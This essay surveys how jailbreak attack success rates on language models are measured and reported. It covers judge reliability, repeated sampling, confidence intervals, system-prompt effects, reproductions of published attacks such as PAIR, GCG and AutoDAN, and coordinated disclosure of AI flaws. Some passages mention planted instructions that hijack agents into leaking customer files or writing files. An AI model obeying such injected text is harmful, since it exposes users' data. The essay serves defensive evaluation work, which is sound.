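When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared, and ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as one for every attack and model. If the target had written a new answer for each verdict, some of those answers would almost certainly have been refusals, and the rate would have fallen whatever the judge's temperature. The constant rate makes sense if the judge read the same answer ten times. The researchers attribute the decline entirely to randomness in the judge. The 12-to-24-point drop therefore measures how consistently Llama Guard labels a fixed answer. The resampling by Hughes and colleagues is better evidence of how often a jailbreak works when someone sends it again, since the drop reveals little about that.

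The drop also doesn't establish that single verdicts overstate the success rate. Suppose that 98% of PAIR's answers were truly harmful and that the judge labelled harmful answers correctly 98% of the time. Using one verdict per answer would then give a success rate of 96%, and requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row would give 80%. These match the study's two figures, but in this example the 96% is much closer to the true rate. Borderline answers that the judge sometimes labels harmful could produce a similar drop, in which case the researchers would be right that single verdicts inflate the rate. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require reliable human labels for the answers.

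The same arithmetic can explain the Crescendo result. If a judge at temperature 1 recognised each harmful answer nine times out of ten, a success rate of 86% would fall to 30% under the ten-verdict rule, close to the reported 32%. The paper's introduction describes this effect backwards, saying that a higher judge temperature inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. The results section reports the 54 points as a fall under the ten-verdict rule. That is more plausible, because a noisier judge should be less likely to give the same verdict ten times in a row.

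The amount of data is also uncertain. The results section describes an evaluation set of ten prompts, or 50 runs per condition with five seeds, but the error bars in the appendix are for 1,000 prompts and 5,000 runs. For a measured rate of 80%, the margin of error is about one percentage point with 5,000 runs and about 11 points with 50. In one case, changing only the attack's seed moved the success rate by 50 points, which the researchers attributed partly to the small evaluation set.

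Their advice on the target model's temperature is also hard to accept. They write that it "need not be reported", despite the shifts of up to 18 points, because the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know which attack is strongest, but a developer who measures 60% where a tester reported 78% needs to know whether the two used the same temperature.

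If the problem is a noisy judge, running it at temperature zero takes less computation than collecting ten verdicts, although it doesn't always work on hosted services. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running the judge a few times and reporting how often its verdicts change, which keeps the judge's noise separate from the success rate.

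A consistent judge can still be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with a simple rule that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. For one translation-based attack, the success rate was 96% under the rule and 2.7% under the AI judge. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. The rule always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so it would count those 31 as successes however many times they were scored.

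### Repeating each attack from the start

To find out whether an attack works reliably, a tester has to send it repeatedly and judge each answer. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) propose doing this for every attack. Most of the team work at Fuel iX Applied Research, part of the technology company TELUS Digital. They used GPT-4o at temperature 1 to write 384 different attacks, run the simulated application being attacked, and judge the results. They sent each attack 50 times, starting every trial with no chat history.

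The result is a success rate for each attack, whereas most studies record only a yes or no. Many of the 384 attacks had rates near zero, and the rest were spread across higher values. Trying each attack once would produce the same average but hide this spread. It would also sometimes record a success for an attack that works 5% of the time, or a failure for one that works 80% of the time.

Freenor and colleagues justify the extra trials by pointing out that attackers have limited time and money. They define "discoverability" as how likely someone is to see an attack succeed when they try it. Two sets of attacks can have the same average success rate even if one contains a few prompts that nearly always work and the other contains many that rarely do. A developer would probably want to start with the first set, because its prompts are easy to confirm and retest.

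This proposal gives supporters of the strict rule most of what they want without an all-or-nothing threshold. It records an attack that works in 45 of 50 trials as 90% reliable, whereas a rule requiring success in all 50 would count it as a failure, the same as an attack that never works.

The main drawback is cost. The experiment took 19,200 runs instead of 384, and the researchers chose 50 trials per attack largely because more would have been too expensive. They report that the rates had settled by 50 trials, but an attack that works half the time still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. An attack with no successes in 50 trials could have a true rate of nearly 6%, so the group near zero may include attacks that would work for someone who kept trying. The judge also ran at temperature 1, so each attack's rate includes some of the judge's inconsistency as well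 as the target's. One model wrote, received and judged the attacks, so the spread of rates could be different on another system.

### What a strict threshold leaves out

Supporters of ASR@N can agree that a reliable attack is worse than an unreliable one and still object to ignoring the unreliable one. Planted instructions that hijack 1% of the agents that read them would fall far short of OpenAI's 50% threshold, but they would still succeed about 100 times on a page that 10,000 agents visit. If each success sends a customer's private files to a stranger, the attack's low success rate does not reduce the harm to those customers.

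Nguyen and colleagues show how much a strict rule could miss. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, their AI judge found no successes. When they collected 100 answers to each request at temperature 0.8, the judge found at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal manual review found 42%. A strict rule requiring all 100 answers to succeed would almost certainly have counted none of the requests, and a tester relying on it would have reported no problem. Llama 2 is an old and small model, and some of its answers were incoherent, so the exact share means little for current products.

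The same experiment also gives some support to the other side. Under the keyword rule, all 50 requests had at least one "success" in 100 answers, more than double the share that the researchers found by hand. Counting any success increases a judge's false alarms, but requiring repeated success increases its misses. Someone could reasonably prefer false alarms when the possible harm is severe, because a person can read the few flagged answers and throw out the mistakes but is unlikely to reread attacks that a strict rule has discarded.

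A developer can reproduce an attack that doesn't work every time. Ten attempts with a prompt that works 30% of the time, about the average that Hughes and colleagues found for text, give a 97% chance of at least one success. For a prompt that works 1% of the time, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance. Repeating a prompt that often is tedious by hand but easy to automate, as long as the report warns the developer to expect refusals and keep trying. A bounty program with limited staff may still have to set a minimum success rate, but that only determines which reports it pays for and checks first.

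Requiring the same result every time makes more sense when the result is safe behaviour. Aleksandrov and colleagues gave agents tasks such as handling customer records while other people or planted documents pushed them to break security rules. An agent passed a run only if it met every security condition. On the customer-record tasks, agents passed 88% of single runs, but their estimated chance of passing five in a row was 74%. The remaining 26% is the estimated chance of at least one failure in five runs, which ASR@N measures from the attacker's side. Requiring an attack to succeed in every run would have made the same agents look safer as more runs were added.

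## The case for reporting a rate only with its conditions and its error

Supporters of ASR@N and of all-of-*k* success want testers to publish the right percentage, while other researchers worry more about how readers use it. People compare success rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger, but a rate also depends on the requests, the judge, the number of attempts and the target's settings. If two testers chose these differently, the gap between their percentages may have little to do with safety.

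Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They compare jailbreak testing to a hypothetical drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard one. The new drug looks better, but the researchers counted survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the standard one, so the rates would not be comparable even if more patients enrolled.

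### What makes two rates comparable

An estimand is the quantity a study is meant to measure. In a jailbreak test, it might be the chance that a harmful request drawn from some population succeeds at least once in ten attempts. To define it, a tester must specify what counts as success, which population the requests come from, and what the attacker can do. The published attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of this quantity, made with a limited set of requests and an imperfect judge.

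Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. The drug trial comparison fails because the estimands differ. A jailbreak test can have a sensible estimand and still not measure it validly, for example because the judge mistakes odd answers for harmful ones.

In a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, Generation Exploitation, which samples answers under many different settings, scored 89%, and GCG scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation could draw on 392 answers to each request, while GCG got one. A request with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the 58-point gap doesn't show which attack is more effective. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using the prompts it produces before its final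 one.

The team then reran part of that study to see how the sampling settings affect the results, collecting 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each setting. On Llama 2 13B, about 20% of single answers succeeded under every setting except the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

Both can be true because the same average success rate can come from a few requests that often succeed or from many that sometimes do. Higher temperatures spread the successes over more requests. A tester who reports only the temperature or only the number of attempts leaves out part of the explanation.

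### Plain resampling against 17 jailbreaks

The team's best-known result is that repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as the best elaborate jailbreak. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests, and counted a request as broken if any of about 50 attempts succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at temperature 2. Their judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had a published rate of 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The researchers conclude that anyone proposing a new attack should show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

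That advice is sound, but the 83% figure is weakly supported. The two studies used different judges, as the team points out. Many of the 160 "harmful" requests are also fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using dating apps for adults. In the earlier study, Llama 2 7B "failed" on 31% of the requests at the first attempt, with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless.

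The judge may also have inflated the 83% in Chouldechova and colleagues' test. In the resampling test by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, a classifier from the same source as that judge counted 80% of the requests as broken, nearly double the share found by manual review. If the 83% is similarly inflated, resampling would still be competitive with many of the 17 methods, though perhaps not with the best one.

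### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge can make two kinds of error, so it has two accuracy figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge labels harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{measured} = \text{sensitivity}\times\alpha + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\alpha)$$

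If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the true success rate is 10%, then 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless answers. The measured rate is 18%, nearly double the true rate, and half of the recorded successes are false positives. Collecting more answers would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. With the same judge, a system that never produces a harmful answer would have a measured rate of 10%.

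A tester who knows both accuracy figures can work backwards:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured}-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Here the correction gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80, which is the true rate of 10%. It works only if the judge's error rates hold for the answers in this test. A judge that people have checked on one model's answers may do worse on another's.

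Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the judge's errors alone create a false difference between two systems. Both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet system A scores 46% and system B scores 60% if the judge catches 76% of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while the figures for B are 90% and 30%. If B's true rate fell to 40%, it would still score 54%, so the safer system would rank as more dangerous.

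Something like this may have happened with two Claude models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put them at 64% and 36%. Which model looks safer depends on the judge, and the success rates alone can't show which judge is more accurate.

Judges can also reorder attacks. The translation attack mentioned earlier was one of eight methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested on three small models, using the refusal-phrase rule, the classifier and an AI judge. These are the average success rates over the three models for three of the eight methods, and for all of them together:

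| Attack | Refusal-phrase rule | Classifier | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first under the rule and the classifier, and last under the AI judge. No judge is consistently stricter than the others, since the classifier scores translation far higher than the AI judge does and DeepInception far lower. A reader therefore can't convert one judge's scores into another's by subtracting a fixed amount.

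The ranking of the models was more consistent across judges. Vicuna had the highest average success rate under all three. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, found a similar pattern across 79 models, where success rates under a refusal-phrase rule and under an AI judge had a correlation of 0.86. A correlation that high is enough to separate very weak models from very strong ones, but two models with similar scores could easily swap places when the judge changes.

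### Subtracting a baseline

Testers can remove some of the judge's error by also measuring how often the system gives harmful answers without a jailbreak, then subtracting that rate from the rate with one. If the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, its false alarms cancel out, and the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the 90% judge, a true increase of 20 points would appear as 16 points.

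In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight systems, first as written and then with jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The researchers found that AI judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, so both shares are probably too high. The gap is more trustworthy if the judges were as accurate on jailbroken answers as on ordinary ones. They may not have been, because some jailbreaks produce encoded or strangely formatted text. The team left one attack out of the results because its judging system couldn't handle it properly.

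The previous version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to take the fall in their headline number as evidence that models have become safer, because the systems, requests, attacks and judges all changed between versions.

Even human reviewers need a clear definition of success. Nine reviewers labeled 40 of the 859 answers used to tune the AI judges, and a single reviewer labeled the rest. The nine reviewers' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 on the final verdict, but 0.54 on whether an answer treated the harmful behavior as acceptable and 0.63 on how much practical help it gave.

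### Sampling error and the Wilson interval

Even with a perfect judge, a rate from a few attempts is imprecise. A prompt that works half the time will sometimes succeed in eight of ten attempts by luck, and a tester would then report 80%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

The formula in most introductory textbooks works badly for small samples. For eight successes in ten, it gives 55% to 105%. For no successes in ten, it gives an interval of exactly zero, as if ten refusals proved that the attack never works. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true rate *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that *p* itself would produce. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* independent trials, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

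$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Successes | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

The second and third rows both describe an "80% success rate", but the result in the second row is compatible with an attack that fails half the time. Many jailbreak studies use 50 requests. At that size, a measured rate of 50% has an interval of about 37% to 63%, so a ten-point difference between two attacks may be due to chance.

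The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the judge's mistakes turn a true rate of 10% into a measured rate of 18%, testing more samples will narrow the interval around 18% without correcting the error.

### Why repeated samples are not new requests

The Wilson formula assumes that trials are independent, and testers often break this assumption by sampling several answers to each request. Suppose a tester samples ten answers to each of ten requests and gets 80 successes in 100. The formula gives an interval of 71% to 87%. But if eight requests always succeed and two never do, the nine answers after the first to each request add no information. The tester has seen eight successes in ten, and the interval for a new request should be 49% to 94%.

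Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between requests. It is 0 if every request has the same *p*, and 1 if every request always succeeds or always fails. With K requests and *m* answers to each, the sample is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

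independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, the tester's 100 answers are worth about 18, and the interval is roughly 57% to 92%. Sampling more answers soon stops helping. With ten requests and ρ at 0.5, even a million answers would be worth only about 20 independent ones, so the tester needs more requests.

Real values of ρ are probably high. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment, many requests had success rates near zero at low temperatures even though the average was about 20%. The three requests from the earlier ASR@N example, with *p* = 0.9, 0.05 and 0, have a ρ of about 0.79.

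The interval to report depends on the claim. Someone who says "this prompt works on this request about 80% of the time" can treat repeated attempts as independent trials, because the claim is about that one request. If the claim is that an attack works on 80% of harmful requests, the interval has to be based on requests, and the simplest method is to calculate a success rate for each request and measure how much those rates vary. Breakdowns by topic also need intervals based on requests. The MLCommons benchmark has 24 requests for each type of harm, and applying more attacks to the same 24 gives little evidence of how a system would treat a 25th.

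### System prompts can move the rate a long way

Researchers usually test models with no system prompt or a standard one, but companies that build products on a model write their own. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the system prompt affects how well jailbreaks work. They ran three attacks (PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA) against seven open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. They created the attack prompt for each request once, then changed only the system prompt, using either none or one of five short descriptions of a personality, such as an open or a conscientious person. None of the descriptions mentioned safety, and the temperature was always zero.

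LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B changed the most, rising from 2% with no system prompt to 58% with one of the personalities. Those rates are 1 and 29 successes out of 50 requests, with Wilson intervals of about 0% to 10% and 44% to 71%, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Personalities could also protect a model, as when a different one lowered AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%.

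Judge error doesn't explain the rise either. Park and colleagues checked their GPT-4 judge against three human experts on 100 answers. The judge missed 13.2% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. The correction formula turns 58% into about 65%, but it turns 2% into about −3%, an impossible rate, so its results need caution. The 4.8% comes from only three mistakes in 62 harmless answers, and the judge may make fewer mistakes on a model that nearly always refuses outright.

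Park and colleagues emphasize that at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. However, only four of those increases exceeded ten points, and some came to a single request. Taking the highest of five results also tends to produce an increase by chance. Across all 21 combinations, the median gap between the highest and lowest rates was ten points, and four combinations had gaps of more than 30.

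The 56-point rise may also depend on the requests. It appeared again with a larger set of 520 requests from the same source, AdvBench. But on two other sets, LAA never succeeded against Llama 2 7B with any of the system prompts. A developer couldn't have predicted from one set of requests how much a system prompt would matter on another.

More ordinary system prompts had large effects too. Park and colleagues used 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, such as tutors, editors and software engineers, as system prompts. With these roles, LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B ranged from 10% to 86%, compared with 2% with no system prompt. On Llama 2 13B it ranged from 4% to 64%, compared with 14% with no system prompt. The same role often had very different effects on the two models, so a list of "safe" roles would not be much use.

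Helm and colleagues provide a second direct test, with more system prompts but only one model. They had an AI model write 100 system prompts for Gemma 3 4B and sent each version the same attacks. The attacks' success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across the system prompts. Some of the 100 prompts were explicit safety instructions, so the range partly reflects the effect of telling a model to be careful. With more than 2,600 test prompts, however, chance can account for only a small part of the range.

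All of these models are small, and none had the separate safeguard classifiers that protect many commercial products. A classifier that blocks a request before the model sees it should be less sensitive to the model's personality, so the size of the effect in large commercial systems is still unknown. But the evidence is strong enough that a report shouldn't use a rate measured without a system prompt to describe a product that has one.

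### Temperature matters less on its own

Park and colleagues also varied the target's temperature on Llama 2 7B. With no system prompt, LAA's success rate rose from 2% at temperature zero to 20% at temperature 1, the setting the attack's inventors had used. Someone trying to reproduce their result at temperature zero could wrongly conclude that the attack barely works.

Temperature also changed the effect of the personalities, but not in a consistent direction. For LAA, success rates varied most across personalities at temperature zero and became more similar as temperature rose. AutoDAN showed the opposite pattern. PAIR showed no clear trend, though its rates never exceeded 18%.

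The largest change that either Park and colleagues or Qualcomm's "The Great Pretender" attributed to the target's temperature alone was 18 points, much smaller than the largest effects of system prompts and judges. But temperature matters more when testers make many attempts and count any success, as the experiment with 49 answers showed.

### Do published rates hold up when the conditions match?

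If conditions explain most disagreements between studies, matching the conditions should produce similar rates. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 published attacks. They built a system in which AI agents read a paper, write code for the attack, and check the code against the paper. For each attack, they used the same target model and requests as the original study and, where they could, the same judge.

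On average, the reproduced success rate was 0.26 percentage points above the published one. That average flatters the results, because rates that came out too high cancel those that came out too low. The average gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and the individual gaps ran from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed by more than ten. (Three of the printed gaps don't match the rates printed beside them. Recalculating them raises the average gap to 5.9 points.)

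The procedure was also biased towards agreement, because it tried to correct reproduced rates only when they were too low. If a rate was more than ten points too low, a second AI agent looked for the cause and tried to repair the code. For the six attacks that qualified, the repairs cut the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. By those figures, the overall average without repairs would have been about 1.5 points too low, which is still close.

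A paper's description of an attack is sometimes not enough to reproduce its success rate. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions that also drew on the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the original papers had reported an average of 77.0%. The gap between the two versions was about five points for two simple attacks and 48.6 points for the most complicated one. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks for their large gaps, so the average gap across all the attacks is probably smaller. They attribute most of the gap to details that papers leave out, such as default settings and what the program does after a failed call.

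Maple and colleagues, by contrast, report that they couldn't reproduce some published rates when preparing attacks for the MLCommons benchmark. But they tested the attacks on different and often newer models, and used their own definition of success. Some of the original studies had counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, while others required the answer to achieve the harmful goal. Their experience is consistent with the earlier one, in which researchers copied the original conditions and mostly reproduced the published rates.

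Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models under the same conditions. One attack succeeded on every request against Qwen3-14B, on 94% against GPT-5.1 and on none against GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average success rate of the ten models, about 9%, but another attack succeeded against it 82% of the time. Readers could not have predicted these differences from a single rate for an attack or a model.

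*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for two families of attacks, the best single configuration of the attacker's settings failed on some requests where other configurations succeeded. A developer who defends against only the published configuration may leave the model vulnerable on those requests.

### Which conditions are worth the cost?

Reporting everything that could affect a rate would take a lot of work, and no list would ever be complete. Park and colleagues admit that nobody knows which system prompts would make a representative test. A hobbyist with a working jailbreak might reasonably give up if a developer demanded a full statistical study. It helps to ask which conditions have changed results the most:

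| Condition | Largest change found | More typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 96.0% to 2.7% for one attack | 68.3% to 26.8%, averaged over eight attacks |
| System prompt | 2% to 86% on one model | 10 points, the median over 21 combinations |
| Answers per request | 20% to 87%, for 1 and 50 answers | 45 points, the median over four models |
| Attack code | 48.6 points higher with the authors' code | 19.8 points, averaged over five selected attacks |
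| Target temperature | 2% to 20% for one attack | Little change for single answers at moderate settings |

The figures for answers per request come from the GCG tests by Beyer and colleagues described earlier. The table is a rough guide, since the studies used different models and the largest changes come from researchers who were looking for them. Still, the judge and the number of answers stand out in both columns. System prompts usually matter less but occasionally matter enormously, and temperature matters least. Besides naming the target model, a tester with time for only two details should give the exact judge and the number of attempts.

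Most of this takes little effort to record. The number of attempts, the temperature and the system prompt fit in a few lines of text, which the tester's software can save automatically. If the tester can't see a hosted product's system prompt, the report can note that. Publishing the number of successes for each request lets readers calculate their own intervals. Checking the judge takes more effort, because someone has to label a sample of answers by hand. Park and colleagues labeled 100, enough to show that their refusal-phrase rule wrongly flagged 53.2% of harmless answers.

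Testing under many conditions is the main burden, since trying six system prompts takes six times as many runs as trying one. Helm and colleagues propose a way to decide which systems to test fully, using fewer runs. They compare a new system's answers to a few test prompts with saved answers from fully tested systems, assuming that systems with similar answers will have similar failures. Among the 100 versions of Gemma, they tried to identify the quarter that were easiest to jailbreak. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.25 and perfect detection scores 1, their method scored 0.73 with ten test prompts and 0.86 with 50. A developer could use it to screen many system prompts, then run full tests on the few that look easiest to jailbreak. The method requires existing full results for similar systems, which favors large companies over outside testers.

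Testers can also report their conditions without publishing dangerous material. Maple and colleagues record model identifiers, sampling settings, software versions and dates, but they withhold the attack prompts and the judge's exact configuration. Approved auditors can examine these privately. Everyone else has to trust the auditors and can't repeat the test.

Chouldechova and colleagues make their demands only of people who want to compare rates. One well-documented example is enough for a tester who only wants to show that a failure is possible. The developer who receives the example needs to know exactly what the tester sent and to which system, but doesn't need a confidence interval before starting to investigate.

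## The case for reporting jailbreaks like software vulnerabilities

Software companies already have a routine for getting those details from an outside tester to the people who need them. In coordinated disclosure, the tester reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after an agreed period called the embargo. The practice is about 30 years old. US civilian agencies must now have a policy for it, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). Jailbreaks are mostly shared in other ways. Many end up on social media, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), and a tester who wants to warn a dozen affected organizations may spend a day or more filling in forms.

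### From private report to public record

Under its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a private report of a flaw in its software within three business days. Reporting privately gives the company time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. It also protects the tester, because following the process is a sign of good faith if the company considers legal action.

OpenAI's security team then investigates whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and may ask the tester for more information. For most software flaws, investigating means reproducing the problem. Once the vendor has reproduced it, later readers no longer have to rely only on the tester's word.

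After confirming the flaw, the company often reserves a CVE identifier, which stays private until publication. Hundreds of people may eventually discuss the bug, including customers, rival researchers and makers of security scanners, and they can use the identifier to confirm they mean the same one. MITRE, the nonprofit that manages the list, authorizes other organizations to issue identifiers within their own areas and settles disputes. The identifier only names a flaw and does not indicate how urgently it needs fixing, as speakers explained at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026).

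The public record also lists the affected versions. For example, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a vulnerability database run from Luxembourg, lists a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a product that programmers use to store and manage code. The flaw affects releases from 16.0 to just before 17.6.5, along with early releases of 17.7 and 17.8. Customers can therefore tell from their version number whether they need to update. With most installed software, someone can also use the list to retest the flaw later, by installing the last affected version to see it and then the next version to check that it is gone.

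Finally, the vendor releases a fix and publishes the record, usually with credit to the tester. Customers learn that they need to update, and other researchers can check the fix. There is some evidence that the threat of publication makes vendors act faster. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a reporting tool for AI flaws, cites a 2010 study in which disclosure greatly sped up companies' patches.

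The CVE Program's recent *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires AI companies whose systems find bugs in other people's software to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate it, and give the affected versions as precisely as they can. The pilot doesn't cover jailbreaks, but few jailbreak reports would meet its standard.

### When several companies have the same flaw

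If one company announces a fix for a shared flaw, attackers learn where to look in other companies' products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University exists partly to prevent this. It has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*.

A tester can send CERT/CC one report through its online platform, VINCE. Specialists review the report, identify the affected vendors, and notify them so they can prepare fixes before publication. CERT/CC can then issue CVE identifiers and publish a vulnerability note describing the flaw for all the affected vendors and their customers. Since CERT/CC doesn't sell the products, it has no commercial reason to hide a finding, and no single vendor can postpone publication forever.

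Jailbreaks seem well suited to this part of the process because a technique that works on one company's model often works on another's. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, makes this point in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. She says a tester who finds a problem in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors' products share it.

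CERT/CC has also handled at least one AI flaw that resembles a jailbreak, in that an input made a model give the wrong output. The security firm Skylight Cyber found that it could get malicious files past Cylance, a malware detector built on machine learning. Cattell and colleagues report that CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about the flaw in 2019 but that it never received a CVE identifier. The note still warned Cylance's customers, so a public notice doesn't have to wait for a CVE decision. In 2024, CERT/CC staff published a report on the lessons of coordinating AI cases.

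### Can a jailbreak receive a CVE identifier?

The CVE Program appears to have no program-wide rule on whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. Its definition of a vulnerability, as Cattell and colleagues quote it, requires harm to "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". An attack that makes an agent hand over a customer's files clearly harms confidentiality. The definition fits badly when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, because the chatbot has exposed nobody's data and still runs normally, even though the result may be far more dangerous.

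In practice, the organizations that issue identifiers make this decision. OpenAI is one of them, and its policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behavior or content. OpenAI also generally reserves no identifiers for flaws, even conventional ones, on its own servers. Customers can't install a server-side fix, so they couldn't act on a list of affected versions.

According to minutes of the CVE Board, the program's AI working group has drafted a playbook to clarify when AI-related flaws, including prompt injection, should get an identifier. The group thinks most of the problems lie in applications built on models, and NVIDIA likewise argues that fixes for attacks on models belong in the surrounding system. Anyone who files a jailbreak also has to classify its underlying cause. The program's standard list of causes has an entry for faulty handling of text that goes into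 a model's prompt, but CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* warns that a jailbreak may need a different entry.

The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaks can affect whether a flaw gets an identifier. The GitLab flaw got one, and so did a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let planted instructions make an agent write files. A jailbreak that used similar wording to get forbidden text from a chatbot probably would not get one.

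Jailbreaks can still get public identifiers from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), whose February 2026 entries include some that affect several models. These identifiers help people cite an attack and notice duplicates. But the GitLab record is useful to a later tester mainly because of its version list, and companies that run hosted models rarely publish anything equivalent. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of these services often can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders can't reproduce a problem once the company has fixed it.

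### Adapting the routine to systems that make mistakes

Cattell and colleagues wanted to keep the process for reporting software vulnerabilities but change what counts as a reportable problem. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's stated purpose and limits. This definition covers bias and other failures that involve no attacker, and it allows for some mistakes, which are expected of AI systems. For example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter may require the vendor to change how the filter works.

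Their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, has four parts:

- The developer publishes an extended model card, a document that states what the model is for and what it should not do.
- The developer expands that description when people start using the model in common ways that nobody foresaw.
- An independent panel decides disputed cases.
- An automated process helps testers submit problems and helps developers reproduce them.

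The panel addresses a problem that software vendors seldom face. A developer can reject a report by saying that the model makes errors at a known rate and that the tester has found a few of them. A tester can also collect unlucky examples that look damning but prove little. Someone without a stake in the outcome has to decide whether the failures are frequent or severe enough to count. The organizers of a public testing event at the DEF CON hacking conference tried this idea in 2024, with model cards, statistical reports and a panel. Longpre and colleagues say the event showed that the approach is feasible. However, a supervised event with a cooperating developer is an easier setting than an unsolicited report to a company that doesn't want it.

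### What belongs in a flaw report

In March 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard form as one of three conventions to borrow from software security. The other two are disclosure programs at AI companies and safe harbors, which are promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The paper has 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize what the form asks for. Most of the fields would help someone repeat the finding:

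| Field | Use to someone repeating the test |
|---|---|
| System | Identifies the product or model to test |
| Timestamps | Help the developer find its logs and work out which version was running |
| Description of the flaw | Tells the tester what result to look for |
| Steps to reproduce | Supply the input and the procedure |
| How often bad outputs appear | Gives a rate to compare with the new one |
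| Policies violated | Help a judge decide whether an output counts as a failure |
| Tags for setting priorities | Little direct use, though they help the developer sort reports |

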